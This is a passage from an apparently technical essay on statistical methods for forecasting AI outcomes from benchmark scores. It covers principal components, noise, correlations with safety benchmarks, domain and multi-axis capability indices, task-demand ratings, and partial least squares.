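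We can write each component's contribution to R² as λb², where b is the change in the outcome for one unit of movement along the component. Ni's assumption makes b equally likely to be large for every component, so a component with a larger λ is more likely to contribute more. The difference between A and B contributes more than their average only if its b is more than √19, or 4.36, times as large. In the example it is 4.38 times as large. Jolliffe's examples are compatible with the theorem because the theorem gives probabilities for an outcome drawn at random, and the examples are outcomes for which the less likely result occurred.

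### Whether benchmark pools fit the assumptions

Benchmarks and outcomes are not drawn at random, so the theorem's odds can be too low or too high. Outcomes that improve with general progress, such as time horizons over several years, probably correlate positively with almost every benchmark. For the first component, v′c then adds up many positive numbers, while for the others the positive and negative terms largely cancel. If the first component is largely a stand-in for model size, as Kearns argues, it should predict any outcome that grows with size, and the odds for such outcomes are better than the theorem implies.

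Discarded components are more likely to predict the outcome when a forecaster wants to know how models of the same generation differ, for instance which one will sell best to programmers. People often ask such questions because the general ranking doesn't answer them, so the outcomes they ask about tend to depend on other components. Benchmark builders also affect how much variance each component has, because each new test of a popular skill enlarges the component for that skill.

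Hall and Yang give an argument for keeping the leading components that does not rely on random outcomes, and Jones and Artemiou also describe their result. If the forecaster knows nothing about how the outcome relates to the components, keeping those with the largest variance gives the smallest worst-case error. With b limited to 1, dropping the difference between A and B could lose at most 0.1 in variance, whereas dropping the average could lose 1.9. This is a good reason to keep the leading components before seeing any outcomes, but a forecaster who has measured the outcome for 26 models knows something about how it relates to the components and has less reason to prepare for the worst case.

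More benchmarks do not necessarily help. Smith and Artigue (2019), in *The Principal Problem with Principal Components Regression*, argue that a large number of candidate predictors magnifies the method's failings, although people usually consider it most useful when there are many predictors. If all benchmarks correlate at 0.7, keeping one component out of ten discards 9 directions and 27% of the variance, while keeping one out of forty discards 39 directions and 29% of the variance. The share of variance discarded hardly changes, but it covers many more separate skills.

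### Small components are noisy

The best argument for dropping small components is that they are hard to measure. Suppose the correlations given for A and B describe the models' true abilities, and the actual scores also contain independent random noise with a variance of 0.1, a tenth of the true variance. The noise adds 0.1 to the variance of each component:

| | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|
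| Variance without noise | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Variance with noise | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Contribution to R² without noise | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Contribution to R² with noise | 0.42 | 0.23 |

The noise halves what the difference contributes and hardly affects the average. This much noise is realistic. On a 400-question test, a model that gets half the questions right has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. An error of that size accounts for a tenth of the variance in scores if the models' true scores have a standard deviation of about 8 points, and models released in the same few months could easily be that close together.

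The directions are also uncertain. When several components have nearly equal variances, as the last nine do in the example of ten benchmarks, a different sample of models can produce quite different weights. A direction that matters for the outcome is then spread over several estimated components, none of which may look important alone. Green and Romanov (2024), in *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression*, study the case in which the number of data points grows in proportion to the number of predictors, so the sample correlations do not converge to the true ones. Benchmark tables resemble this case, and the one that Zeng and Papailiopoulos filtered has more benchmarks than models.

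The standard error of b is also proportional to 1/√λ, so the estimate for the difference between A and B is 4.4 times as uncertain as the one for the average. This adds no extra error to the forecast for a new model that resembles the old ones, because the model will also lie 4.4 times closer to the mean along that direction. But a developer with new priorities might release a model that lies unusually far from the mean in that direction, and the forecast error would grow in proportion to that distance.

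*Selecting principal components in regression* describes the resulting choice. Dropping the components with small variances always makes the estimates less variable, but it may bias them. Keeping components according to significance tests takes that bias into account but has its own limitations. Tipton's formula for expected accuracy on held-out cases gives a rough sense of this trade-off. With 26 models and the most favourable setting, the expected R² is 0.37 for the average of A and B and 0.88 for both components together. Adding the second component improves expected accuracy here if it truly adds more than about 0.02 to R². This holds only if the forecaster picked that one component in advance. Trying dozens and keeping the best would bring back the overfitting that composite indices avoid.

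### Safety benchmarks and the first capability component

The largest body of AI evidence on what a first component misses comes from research on safety benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, ran a PCA on the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. The first component held 70.8% of the variance, and they used each model's value on it as a capabilities score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each of a range of safety benchmarks, after reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer. These are some of the results, with the square of each correlation as a rough guide to how much of the ranking the first component accounts for:

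| Safety benchmark | Correlation | Square |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| ETHICS (recognising everyday moral norms) | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Chatbot Arena (users' preferences) | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Discrim-Eval (equal treatment in decisions) | 0.33 | 0.11 |
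| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 | 0.10 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 | 0.14 |
| MACHIAVELLI (behaviour in text adventures) | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 | 0.45 |
| WMDP (lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons) | −0.88 | 0.77 |

Ren and colleagues wanted to know which benchmarks let a developer present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, and concluded that about half of them do. They therefore count negative correlations as a good sign. For forecasting, however, a strong negative correlation is as useful as a strong positive one. In the table, the capabilities score predicts sycophancy slightly better than it predicts users' preferences, though in the opposite direction. It is least useful for predicting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and some forms of bias. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.3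 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the true values of several of the weak correlations could be zero.

A low correlation with the first component does not show that the discarded components would predict the outcome better, because the outcome might depend on something that none of the 12 capability benchmarks tests. This seems likely for jailbreaks, since resistance to them depends heavily on how developers train a model to refuse requests. In that case, forecasters would need to add a benchmark, because reweighting the existing ones would not recover the missing information.

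The scoring rule can also determine whether an outcome follows the first component. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual result. If one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90%, and another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%, both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

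*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) reports a similar contrast on R-Judge, which asks models to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. F1 scores combine how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its "unsafe" verdicts are right. Across 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The share of harmless records that each model correctly identified had a correlation of 0.16 with MMLU scores.

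### What later studies of safety benchmarks found

Later studies support the finding that general capability predicts some safety scores poorly. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily AI agents turn to dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

The missing information also does not seem to be a single "safety" direction. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the data behind *Safetywashing* to compare the benchmarks that capability does not explain. Many had very low correlations with one another. The exception was a group of three jailbreak benchmarks, which correlated so clearly that the researchers averaged them.

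Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models, 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated only weakly. Capability benchmarks correlated about as strongly across concepts as within them, as one would expect if a single component covers most of what they measure. Restoring one component for safety would therefore probably not be enough, and a forecaster interested in bias would need a different direction from one interested in refusals.

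A benchmark's name is a poor guide to which direction it belongs to. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. This agrees with an earlier factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues, which placed BBQ in the reasoning factor, and with the correlation of 0.77 that Ren and colleagues found for its clear questions. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models. A forecaster who used it to represent bias would mostly be adding another reasoning test to the pool.

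### Residuals on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench

Capability benchmarks also contain information that a single index misses. Ho and colleagues examined the residuals of the fit behind the original ECI, meaning each model's actual score minus the score that its overall capability implies. They highlight two benchmarks that the index predicts poorly:

| Benchmark | Better than the index implies | Worse than the index implies |
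|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Claude models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| GeoBench (a multimodal test) | Gemini models | Several Claude models |

Random noise would not sort the residuals by developer in this way. Ho and colleagues take the pattern as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and less for multimodal tasks, and that Google DeepMind does the reverse. The pattern matches the "Claudiness" that Burnham found by PCA, but this is hardly independent confirmation because both analyses used essentially the same scores. The pattern could also come partly from the software that evaluators or developers wrapped around the models, because that software can favour one developer's products.

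These residuals have a predictable sign, so a forecaster who predicts a new Claude model's score on SWE-bench Verified from the index alone should expect to guess too low. The residuals might also help predict how much programmers spend on each developer's models, but they may not help with every outcome related to software. When Ho and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified alone to predict time horizons, the R² was negative, so forecasters have to check each outcome separately.

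### Testing an index for missing information

The check requires only the index, the benchmark scores and some models with a known outcome:

1. Regress the outcome on the index and keep the residuals, which are the part of the outcome that the index does not explain.
2. Subtract the score that the index implies from each model's actual score on a benchmark.
3. Regress these benchmark residuals on the outcome residuals. A slope clearly different from zero means that the index has discarded something that would help to predict the outcome.

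If the outcome is one of the index's own inputs, as time horizons are for the ECI, the forecaster should first refit the index without that input. In the example of A and B, the index is the average of the two scores, and the residual on A is half the difference between them. This residual has a correlation of 0.90 with the outcome residuals, so the test would detect the problem even with few models.

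Real cases are usually less clear. With 26 models, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is at least about 0.53. If the index already explains 70% of the variance in the outcome, a discarded direction would have to add about 0.08 to R² to reach that level, so a result near zero does not show that the index is sufficient. Testing the residuals of 20 benchmarks separately at the 5% level also gives about a 64% chance of at least one false positive, if the tests are independent. It is safer to choose one or two groups in advance, such as all the computer-use benchmarks, and average the residuals within each group. Models from one developer also tend to have similar residuals, so five Claude models provide much less evidence than five unrelated ones. If the outcome and the scores both have a time trend, both regressions should include the release date.

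Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on agent-safety benchmarks, using ranks instead of scores. Their index, the average of two knowledge tests (MMLU and GPQA), had a correlation of 0.60 with success on a set of customer-service tasks. After they removed the index's effect from both the safety results and task success, none of three safety benchmarks had a correlation larger than 0.23 with task success. With about 19 models, the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, and Wang and colleagues rightly do not conclude that there is no relation. They found a correlation of 0.72 between the residuals of AgentHarm, which measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and those of a separate jailbreak test. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the index misses something that another benchmark captures well.

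Their work also shows how unreliable such patterns are in small samples. With seven models, they saw an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and the recognition of harmless records on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02, and about a quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Another correlation, between R-Judge and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, fell from 0.41 with 18 models to 0.23 with 25. Before adding a promising residual to a forecast, a forecaster should write down its weights and test them on models released afterwards.

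## Indices with several axes

A forecaster who sets weights in advance needs a reason for choosing them, and the simplest is subject matter. Epoch AI's indices for mathematics and software engineering each use benchmarks from only one subject. Other methods estimate several abilities at once from the whole score matrix, or start from abilities that people define before testing any model. None of these methods uses the outcome being forecast to choose its axes.

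### Capability within one domain

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A domain index can show that strength. In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI fixes each benchmark's difficulty and slope at their values from the general fit, then finds the capability that best matches the model's scores on the mathematics benchmarks alone (the Math ECI) or the software engineering benchmarks alone (the SWE ECI).

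For example, the curve for the hardest tier of FrontierMath predicts a score of about 20% for a model with a general ECI of 155. If the model scores 40% instead, this benchmark alone would imply an ECI of 160. A Math ECI of 160 therefore means that the model does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

A model needs scores on only two benchmarks in a domain to get a domain index, compared with four for the general ECI. To estimate the 90% interval, Epoch AI repeatedly draws a random sample of the model's scores in the domain, with replacement, and refits its capability. With two scores, half the samples contain the same score twice. If one benchmark implies a capability of 150 and the other 160, a quarter of the samples give about 150 and another quarter about 160, so the interval covers the whole gap. If the two benchmarks agree, the interval is much narrower,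 although two scores are still very little evidence.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) applies these indices to Anthropic's models. In most generations, including recent ones, Claude models have a higher SWE ECI and a lower Math ECI than their general ECI. Epoch AI adds that the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 have Math ECIs within one point of their general ECIs, while earlier models had larger gaps. Two models from the same line are weak evidence of a lasting change, especially if their mathematics benchmarks differ from those used for earlier models.

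The gaps also understate how uneven the models are, because the general ECI includes each domain's own benchmarks. Suppose mathematics has a third of the weight in a model's general ECI, and the model would score 150 on mathematics and 156 on everything else. Its general ECI is then 154, so the gap in mathematics appears to be 4 points instead of 6.

### Why domain indices cannot compare rates of progress

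The Math and SWE ECIs cannot show whether models are improving faster at mathematics or at software engineering. Any steady difference in pace disappears into the slopes. Suppose that the general ECI rises by 10 points a year for several years, while models gain 2 logits a year on mathematics benchmarks and 1 on coding benchmarks:

| | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in logits per year | 2.0 | 1.0 |
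| Slope in the general fit (logits per ECI point) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gain in the domain index per year | 10 points | 10 points |

The general fit gives mathematics benchmarks a steeper slope because scores on them rise faster for each point of general capability. The Math ECI then divides by the same slope, which cancels the difference. Epoch AI says this is why all the domain indices rise at the overall pace of the general ECI.

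Departures from the long-run pattern remain visible. If one new model gained 4 logits on mathematics while the slope stayed at 0.20, its Math ECI would rise by 20 points. A developer's models can also move from below average to above average within a domain. To compare the long-run pace of progress in two domains, a forecaster would need a unit that does not come from the models' scores, such as the time skilled people take to do the tasks.

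### The Cyber ECI

The general ECI's pool contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so to build the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI adds 34 of them and refits everything together with the older least-squares method. It then holds the new curves fixed and refits each model's capability on the cybersecurity benchmarks. Some models have a Cyber ECI but no general ECI. Because the joint fit is separate from the general ECI's, the Cyber ECI can lag behind updates to the general index.

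The first version of Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) gives an example of a jump that a domain index can detect. It used about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to compare Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with earlier models. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some observers had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they looked at nearly saturated tests and partly because some results came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

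Even an index for one domain combines skills that may not rise together. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a weakness in software. They measure little of its ability to find weaknesses, and Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for that skill. When Mythos Preview examined curl, which is among the most heavily audited software in the world, it found one minor vulnerability and reported four that were not real. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a large advance in writing exploits but that its advantage in finding vulnerabilities is unclear. A forecaster who used the Cyber ECI to predict how many vulnerabilities AI will discover would have to assume that the two skills improve together.

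### Item response models with several abilities

A domain index uses categories that someone chose by hand. A multidimensional item response model can estimate the abilities from the scores instead. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) gives the standard form, in which each model has a list of abilities θ and each question has a list of loadings a:

probability of a correct answer = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + a_Kθ_K − b)

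Here K is the number of abilities and b is the question's difficulty. Suppose a question has a loading of 1 on mathematics, a loading of 0.5 on reading and a difficulty of 1. A model with an ability of 2 in mathematics and 0 in reading has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and so does a model with 0 in mathematics and 4 in reading. Statisticians call this form compensatory, because a strong skill can make up for a weak one. A non-compensatory form multiplies separate curves for each ability, so a model with a 99% chance of managing the mathematics and a 10% chance of managing the reading would have only about a 10% chance of answering correctly. The non-compensatory form is probably more realistic for many tasks, but it is harder to fit.

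*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) fits four abilities to families of models. Unlike principal components, these abilities can be correlated. Mathematical skill was strongly associated with the amount of training data, and common-sense reasoning was more closely associated with model size. If these associations hold, a developer who adds data without making the model larger will raise some abilities more than others.

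Analysts who name the abilities after fitting them face the same problem as with factors. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) objects that such dimensions are a product of the analysis rather than a hypothesis that the data could reject. An analyst can avoid this by deciding in advance which skills each question needs. *Beyond Scores* (2026) does this for 35 mathematical abilities and estimates them for 41 models from three sets of mathematics questions. *SkillEval* (2026) extracts the list of skills from the questions before fitting.

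### Four axes from a sparse table

The four-axis reworking of the ECI, from the summer of 2026, applies a compensatory model to whole benchmarks. Its builders wanted to put people and AI models on the same scale, which one axis cannot do. Skilled people without specialist training scored 98% on ARC-AGI but only 22% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%. Many models have the opposite pattern, so any single ranking would be wrong about one of the tests. The builders entered nine groups of people as test-takers, from average humans to committees of experts, and named the resulting axes after the benchmarks that depend on each one most purely:

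| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above all nine groups |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but nobody had run the main tests on recent models |

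The scores in the table were too sparse to determine these axes on their own, and repeated fits produced two different sets. The builders then assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and committees at least as good as their members. They also assumed that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last, and by more if more time has passed.

To compare the versions, the builders estimated how much probability each would give to a score left out of the fit, and added up the logarithms of these probabilities. Higher totals are better:

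| Version | Total compared with the final version | Did the runs agree on the axes? |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | −1,000 ± 33 | Yes |
| Three axes, both assumptions | −191 ± 14 | No |
| Four axes, no added assumptions | −107 ± 18 | No |
| Four axes, human ordering only | −109 ± 17 | No |
| Four axes, both assumptions | 0 | Yes |

Four axes predict missing scores much better than one, although part of the gain must come from the human test-takers, whom one axis cannot rank correctly. Ordering the human groups did not improve prediction by itself, so the last improvement came with the assumption that successive releases improve. This assumption makes it risky to extrapolate the axes. If a recent model has few scores, its estimated ability depends partly on the assumption, and a trend line through such estimates would partly reproduce it. To limit this, the index's builders based their forecasts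 mainly on models with well-estimated abilities.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs reached a second solution. It has the same axes and fits the scores equally well, but it places the human groups much lower on the agentic axis. It also moves 18 older or smaller models, while the leading models hardly move. In the solution that the other six runs reached, AI overtakes committees of experts on the agentic axis in mid-2027. In the second solution, AI will soon have passed every human group on that axis. The solutions also differ on whether the best models have passed average people on fluid intelligence. The number of runs that end in each solution depends partly on where they start, so the split does not imply a 40% chance that the second solution is right.

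The human positions on the agentic axis are so uncertain because almost no data constrains them. The builders' list of human scores has none for GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index or SWE-Bench Pro, the three benchmarks that define the axis. It does include OSWorld, where people unfamiliar with the software scored 72%. Most of the other evidence comes from tests that depend mainly on other skills and from the assumed ordering of the human groups.

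Adding axes quickly reduces the number of scores available to estimate each unknown. The original ECI had about five scores per unknown. With four abilities per model and four loadings per benchmark, the same data would have to determine 906 unknowns, with about 1.5 scores for each.

Requiring positive loadings, as the four-axis index does, removes only part of the ambiguity. In the earlier example with two mathematics and two coding benchmarks, it rules out the "maths over coding" factor but still allows the "maths" and "coding" axes to rotate by up to 18 degrees in either direction. At one extreme, the mathematics tests depend on only one skill and the coding tests depend on both, while at the other extreme this is reversed. Both extremes fit the same correlations, but an analyst would describe the two skills quite differently in each case.

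### Rating what each task demands

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", defines its axes in advance instead of estimating them from scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides rubrics for 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are general abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the task is and its "volume", which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5+, with three example tasks per level. A puzzle about someone's false belief might be at level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

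GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Zhou and colleagues then obtained a model's ability on each scale as follows:

1. Keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level than the one of interest.
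2. Calculate the model's success rate at each level of that demand.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to these rates. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

For knowledge of natural science, the first step left 3,785 questions for Llama-3.1-405B, which answered 62% of them correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would lower its average to below 40%, but would not change its success rate at each level or its ability. Running another AI model would not change its ability either. Unlike the domain indices, the scale has an external unit, at least for volume (time) and most fields of knowledge (stages of schooling).

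### How well the ratings predict success

To predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models on that model's past results. Its inputs were the 18 demand ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with one predictor that used word embeddings (numbers that represent the meaning of the words in the question) and another that used a fine-tuned language model. The AUROC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5:

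| New questions come from | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks seen in training | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings help most on unseen benchmarks, the case most like a real forecast. However, the predictions lost the most accuracy there for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the best model tested, the AUROC was 0.85 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on unseen benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this to a shortage of very hard questions. They also found that six of the 18 scales predicted about as well as the full set, so the scales overlap a good deal.

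These results concern new questions for models that have already been tested. They do not show that ADeLe can predict a future model's performance or an outcome such as revenue.

### The argument against extracted factors

Zhou and colleagues object that factor analysis, PCA and item response models are "populational", meaning that a model's result depends on which other models are in the data. The ADeLe Team explains in a later article why this matters more for AI than for people. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if the test-takers differ in it. If every model of one generation has an ability, or none does, no factor for it appears. The structure of human abilities is fairly stable, and psychologists spent decades building varied tests, whereas AI models change every few months and the available tests cover a narrow range. The ADeLe Team argues that this is why one factor analysis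 of language models found three factors and another found one.

A simpler explanation for part of that disagreement is that the three factors were correlated and one of them depended on four unusual tests. This still supports the complaint about narrow tests. The ADeLe Team also finds it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three abilities but perform very unevenly. Both can be true in a factor model, because the part of each score unique to its benchmark can vary as much as needed to fit the data.

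How much it matters that a method is populational depends on the forecast. Omitting an ability that all current models share from a factor analysis does no harm when forecasting how those models differ, because a shared ability can't help predict differences. The omission is more serious in forecasts of later models, which may have abilities that every current model lacks. For an index such as the ECI, a forecaster can limit the problem by freezing the benchmark curves, as Epoch AI does within its domain indices. Each new model's value then depends only on its own scores, although the curves still come from an earlier set of models.

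ADeLe's results depend on the rubrics, on how GPT-4o applies them and on which demands occur together in the questions. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, which uses ADeLe profiles of 21 models, gives the example of a model with an ability of 6 in formal science but 1 in natural science. The model will probably fail a question that needs level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science. The method counts this as a failure in formal science and leaves it out when measuring natural science. Adding more such questions would lower the model's formal science score even though its knowledge had not changed.

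Scores above 5 are particularly uncertain because no question has a rating above 5. To make each curve fall eventually, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and give it half the total weight. This point strongly influences the estimated ability of a model that still answers most level-5 questions correctly. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* finds nearly straight upward trends on most groups of scales, with the best models now above 5 on all of them. The most recent part of those trends is therefore the least reliable.

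ADeLe also cannot measure a skill that has no rubric. Its first version covers only text and has no scale for operating a computer or acting over many steps. Those skills had the largest weights in the second component, which Burnham called "Claudiness". None of the 21 models is a Claude model.

### How many axes the data can support

Extra axes also have a cost at the final step, when the forecaster relates them to an outcome. In the earlier example of Tipton's formula with 26 models, a single index that truly explained 70% of the variance had an expected R² of 0.66 on held-out models. To do equally well, a larger set of predictors would have to explain more of the variance:

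| Predictors | True share of variance needed to match the single index |
|---|---|
| Two axes | 71% |
| Four axes | 74% |
| The 18 ADeLe scales | 91% |

Two to four axes could easily be worth keeping, but 18 scales would need further compression or strong constraints on their weights. For example, to predict the share of a model's revenue that comes from programmers, a forecaster could use only the general ECI and the gap between the SWE ECI and the general ECI. But the table assumes that the forecaster knows each model's position exactly, and errors of a few points matter much more for a small gap between two indices than for the general ECI.

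## Methods that use the outcome to choose directions

The indices and axes described so far take their weights from the benchmark scores, from someone's judgement or from ratings of the tasks. Supervised dimension reduction also uses the outcome being forecast. The forecaster takes the models whose outcome is already known, measures how each benchmark relates to it, and uses those relationships to help choose which directions to keep. This can recover a direction that PCA would drop, but the forecaster has more to estimate from the same few models.

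The earlier example shows how much the methods can differ. Benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.9, and the outcome correlates at 0.8 with A and 0.5 with B. In each row of the table, the squares of the two weights add up to 1:

| Method | Weight on A | Weight on B | Variance | R² | R² × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.90 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| One partial least squares component | 0.85 | 0.53 | 1.81 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
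| Screening that keeps only A | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Full least squares | 0.85 | −0.53 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.17 |

These figures assume that the forecaster knows the correlations exactly. With a small sample the order can change.

### Partial least squares

Partial least squares looks for the direction with the largest covariance with the outcome. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which forecasts Singapore's economic growth, names this as the feature that separates it from principal component regression. The steps are:

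1. Standardise the benchmarks and the outcome, and weight each benchmark by its correlation with the outcome. The weighted sum is the first component.
2. Regress the outcome and every benchmark on that component, and keep the residuals.
3. Repeat both steps on the residuals to get the next component, and stop at the number that predicts best in cross-validation.
4. Regress the outcome on the components.

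For A and B, the first partial least squares component has weights in the ratio 0.8 to 0.5 and does only slightly better than the plain average. The method maximizes squared covariance, which is the squared correlation multiplied by the variance (the last column of the table). The least-squares direction has an R² of 0.89, but models differ so little along it that this product is only 0.17. Partial least squares therefore selects a direction that predicts the outcome less well but along which models differ more.

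Full least squares gives each principal component a coefficient of v′c/λ, where λ is the component's variance. The first partial least squares direction gives it v′c, which is λ times as large. The average of A and B has a variance of 1.9 and their difference has a variance of 0.1, so the weight on the average relative to the difference is 19 times as large in this direction as in the least-squares solution.

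Partial least squares weights high-variance directions more heavily as the number of correlated benchmarks grows. Suppose all benchmarks correlate at 0.7, and the first principal component and one small component each contribute 0.45 to R². One partial least squares component would then reach an R² of 0.49 with ten benchmarks and 0.46 with forty. On a large pool of benchmarks that mostly agree, the first partial least squares component is nearly the same as the first principal component. A second would raise R² to 0.90 in this example, but the forecaster has to estimate it from the little variation that remains after the first.

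Favoring high-variance directions also makes partial least squares stable, because low-variance directions, which are hard to estimate, have little influence on the forecast. But the method will use a low-variance direction if nothing else predicts the outcome. For example, when the outcome correlates at 0.2 with A and −0.2 with B, the first component is exactly the difference between A and B, with an R² of 0.80.

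### Screening before extracting components

Bair and colleagues developed supervised principal components for genetic data, where there are often far more genes than patients. The analyst correlates each predictor with the outcome, drops those whose correlation is weaker than a threshold, and runs an ordinary PCA on the rest. The analyst then uses the first component or two in a regression and chooses the threshold by cross-validation.

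If the threshold is between 0.5 and 0.8, screening keeps only A and R² is 0.64. With a threshold below 0.5, screening keeps both benchmarks and R² falls to 0.44, the value for the plain average. No threshold gives 0.89, because screening tests each benchmark separately and B is useful only in combination with A. In the case with correlations of 0.2 and −0.2, keeping a single benchmark would give an R² of 0.04.

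*Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors* (Bai and Ng, 2006), a draft of an article published in 2008, adapted screening to economic forecasting. An economist can always predict inflation from its own recent values, so a new predictor is useful only if it improves that forecast. Bai and Ng therefore regress future inflation on its recent values and one candidate series at a time, and keep the series if its t statistic exceeds a cut-off such as 1.65. They call the series they keep targeted predictors, and extract principal components from them. A forecaster of AI progress could control for release date in the same way, since a benchmark that only tracks release date adds nothing to a trend line.

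Bai and Ng call this version hard thresholding. They note that a small change in the data can push a series across the cut-off, and that the selected series may be too similar. Their alternative, least angle regression, ranks the predictors jointly. It starts with the predictor most correlated with the outcome and gradually increases its coefficient until another predictor is equally correlated with the unexplained part of the outcome. That predictor is then added, and the process continues. They extract components from the first 30 series in this ranking.

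### The three-pass regression filter

Kelly and Pruitt (2011), in *The Three-Pass Regression Filter*, later a journal article (2015), replace the search for components with three rounds of ordinary regression. The method needs a proxy, a variable that depends on the same factors as the outcome. The outcome itself will do. Applied to AI models, the rounds would be:

1. For each benchmark, regress the models' scores on the proxy. The slope shows how strongly the benchmark responds to whatever drives the outcome.
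2. For each model, regress its scores across the benchmarks on those slopes. The new slope is the model's value on the factor.
3. Regress the outcome on these factor values.

Each regression uses whatever scores exist, so gaps in the table cause little trouble, while principal component regression needs a more elaborate procedure to fill them. This would be an advantage with benchmark data, where most cells are empty. The analyst can also choose a proxy on theoretical grounds. For example, an analyst forecasting revenue from programmers might use the hours they spend with each model as the proxy.

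Partial least squares is a special case of the filter that leaves out the constant Kelly and Pruitt include in every regression. This matters for benchmarks because, according to their closed-form solution, the constant in the second round makes each benchmark's weight equal to its slope minus the average slope. For A and B the slopes are 0.8 and 0.5, so the weights are 0.15 and −0.15, and the filter picks the difference between A and B, with an R² of 0.45. Without the constants, the result is that of partial least squares, with an R² of 0.49.

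When all benchmarks respond to the outcome about equally, subtracting the average slope removes most of what they have in common. A forecaster could correct for this by adding the general index as another predictor in the third round, which would raise R² to 0.89 for A and B.

Kelly and Pruitt prove that the forecasts converge to the best possible ones as the numbers of predictors and observations both grow, even if factors irrelevant to the outcome account for most of the variance in the predictors. The analyst only has to specify the number of relevant factors. However, the proof concerns large samples, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works with 26 models.

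### Ridge and lasso regression

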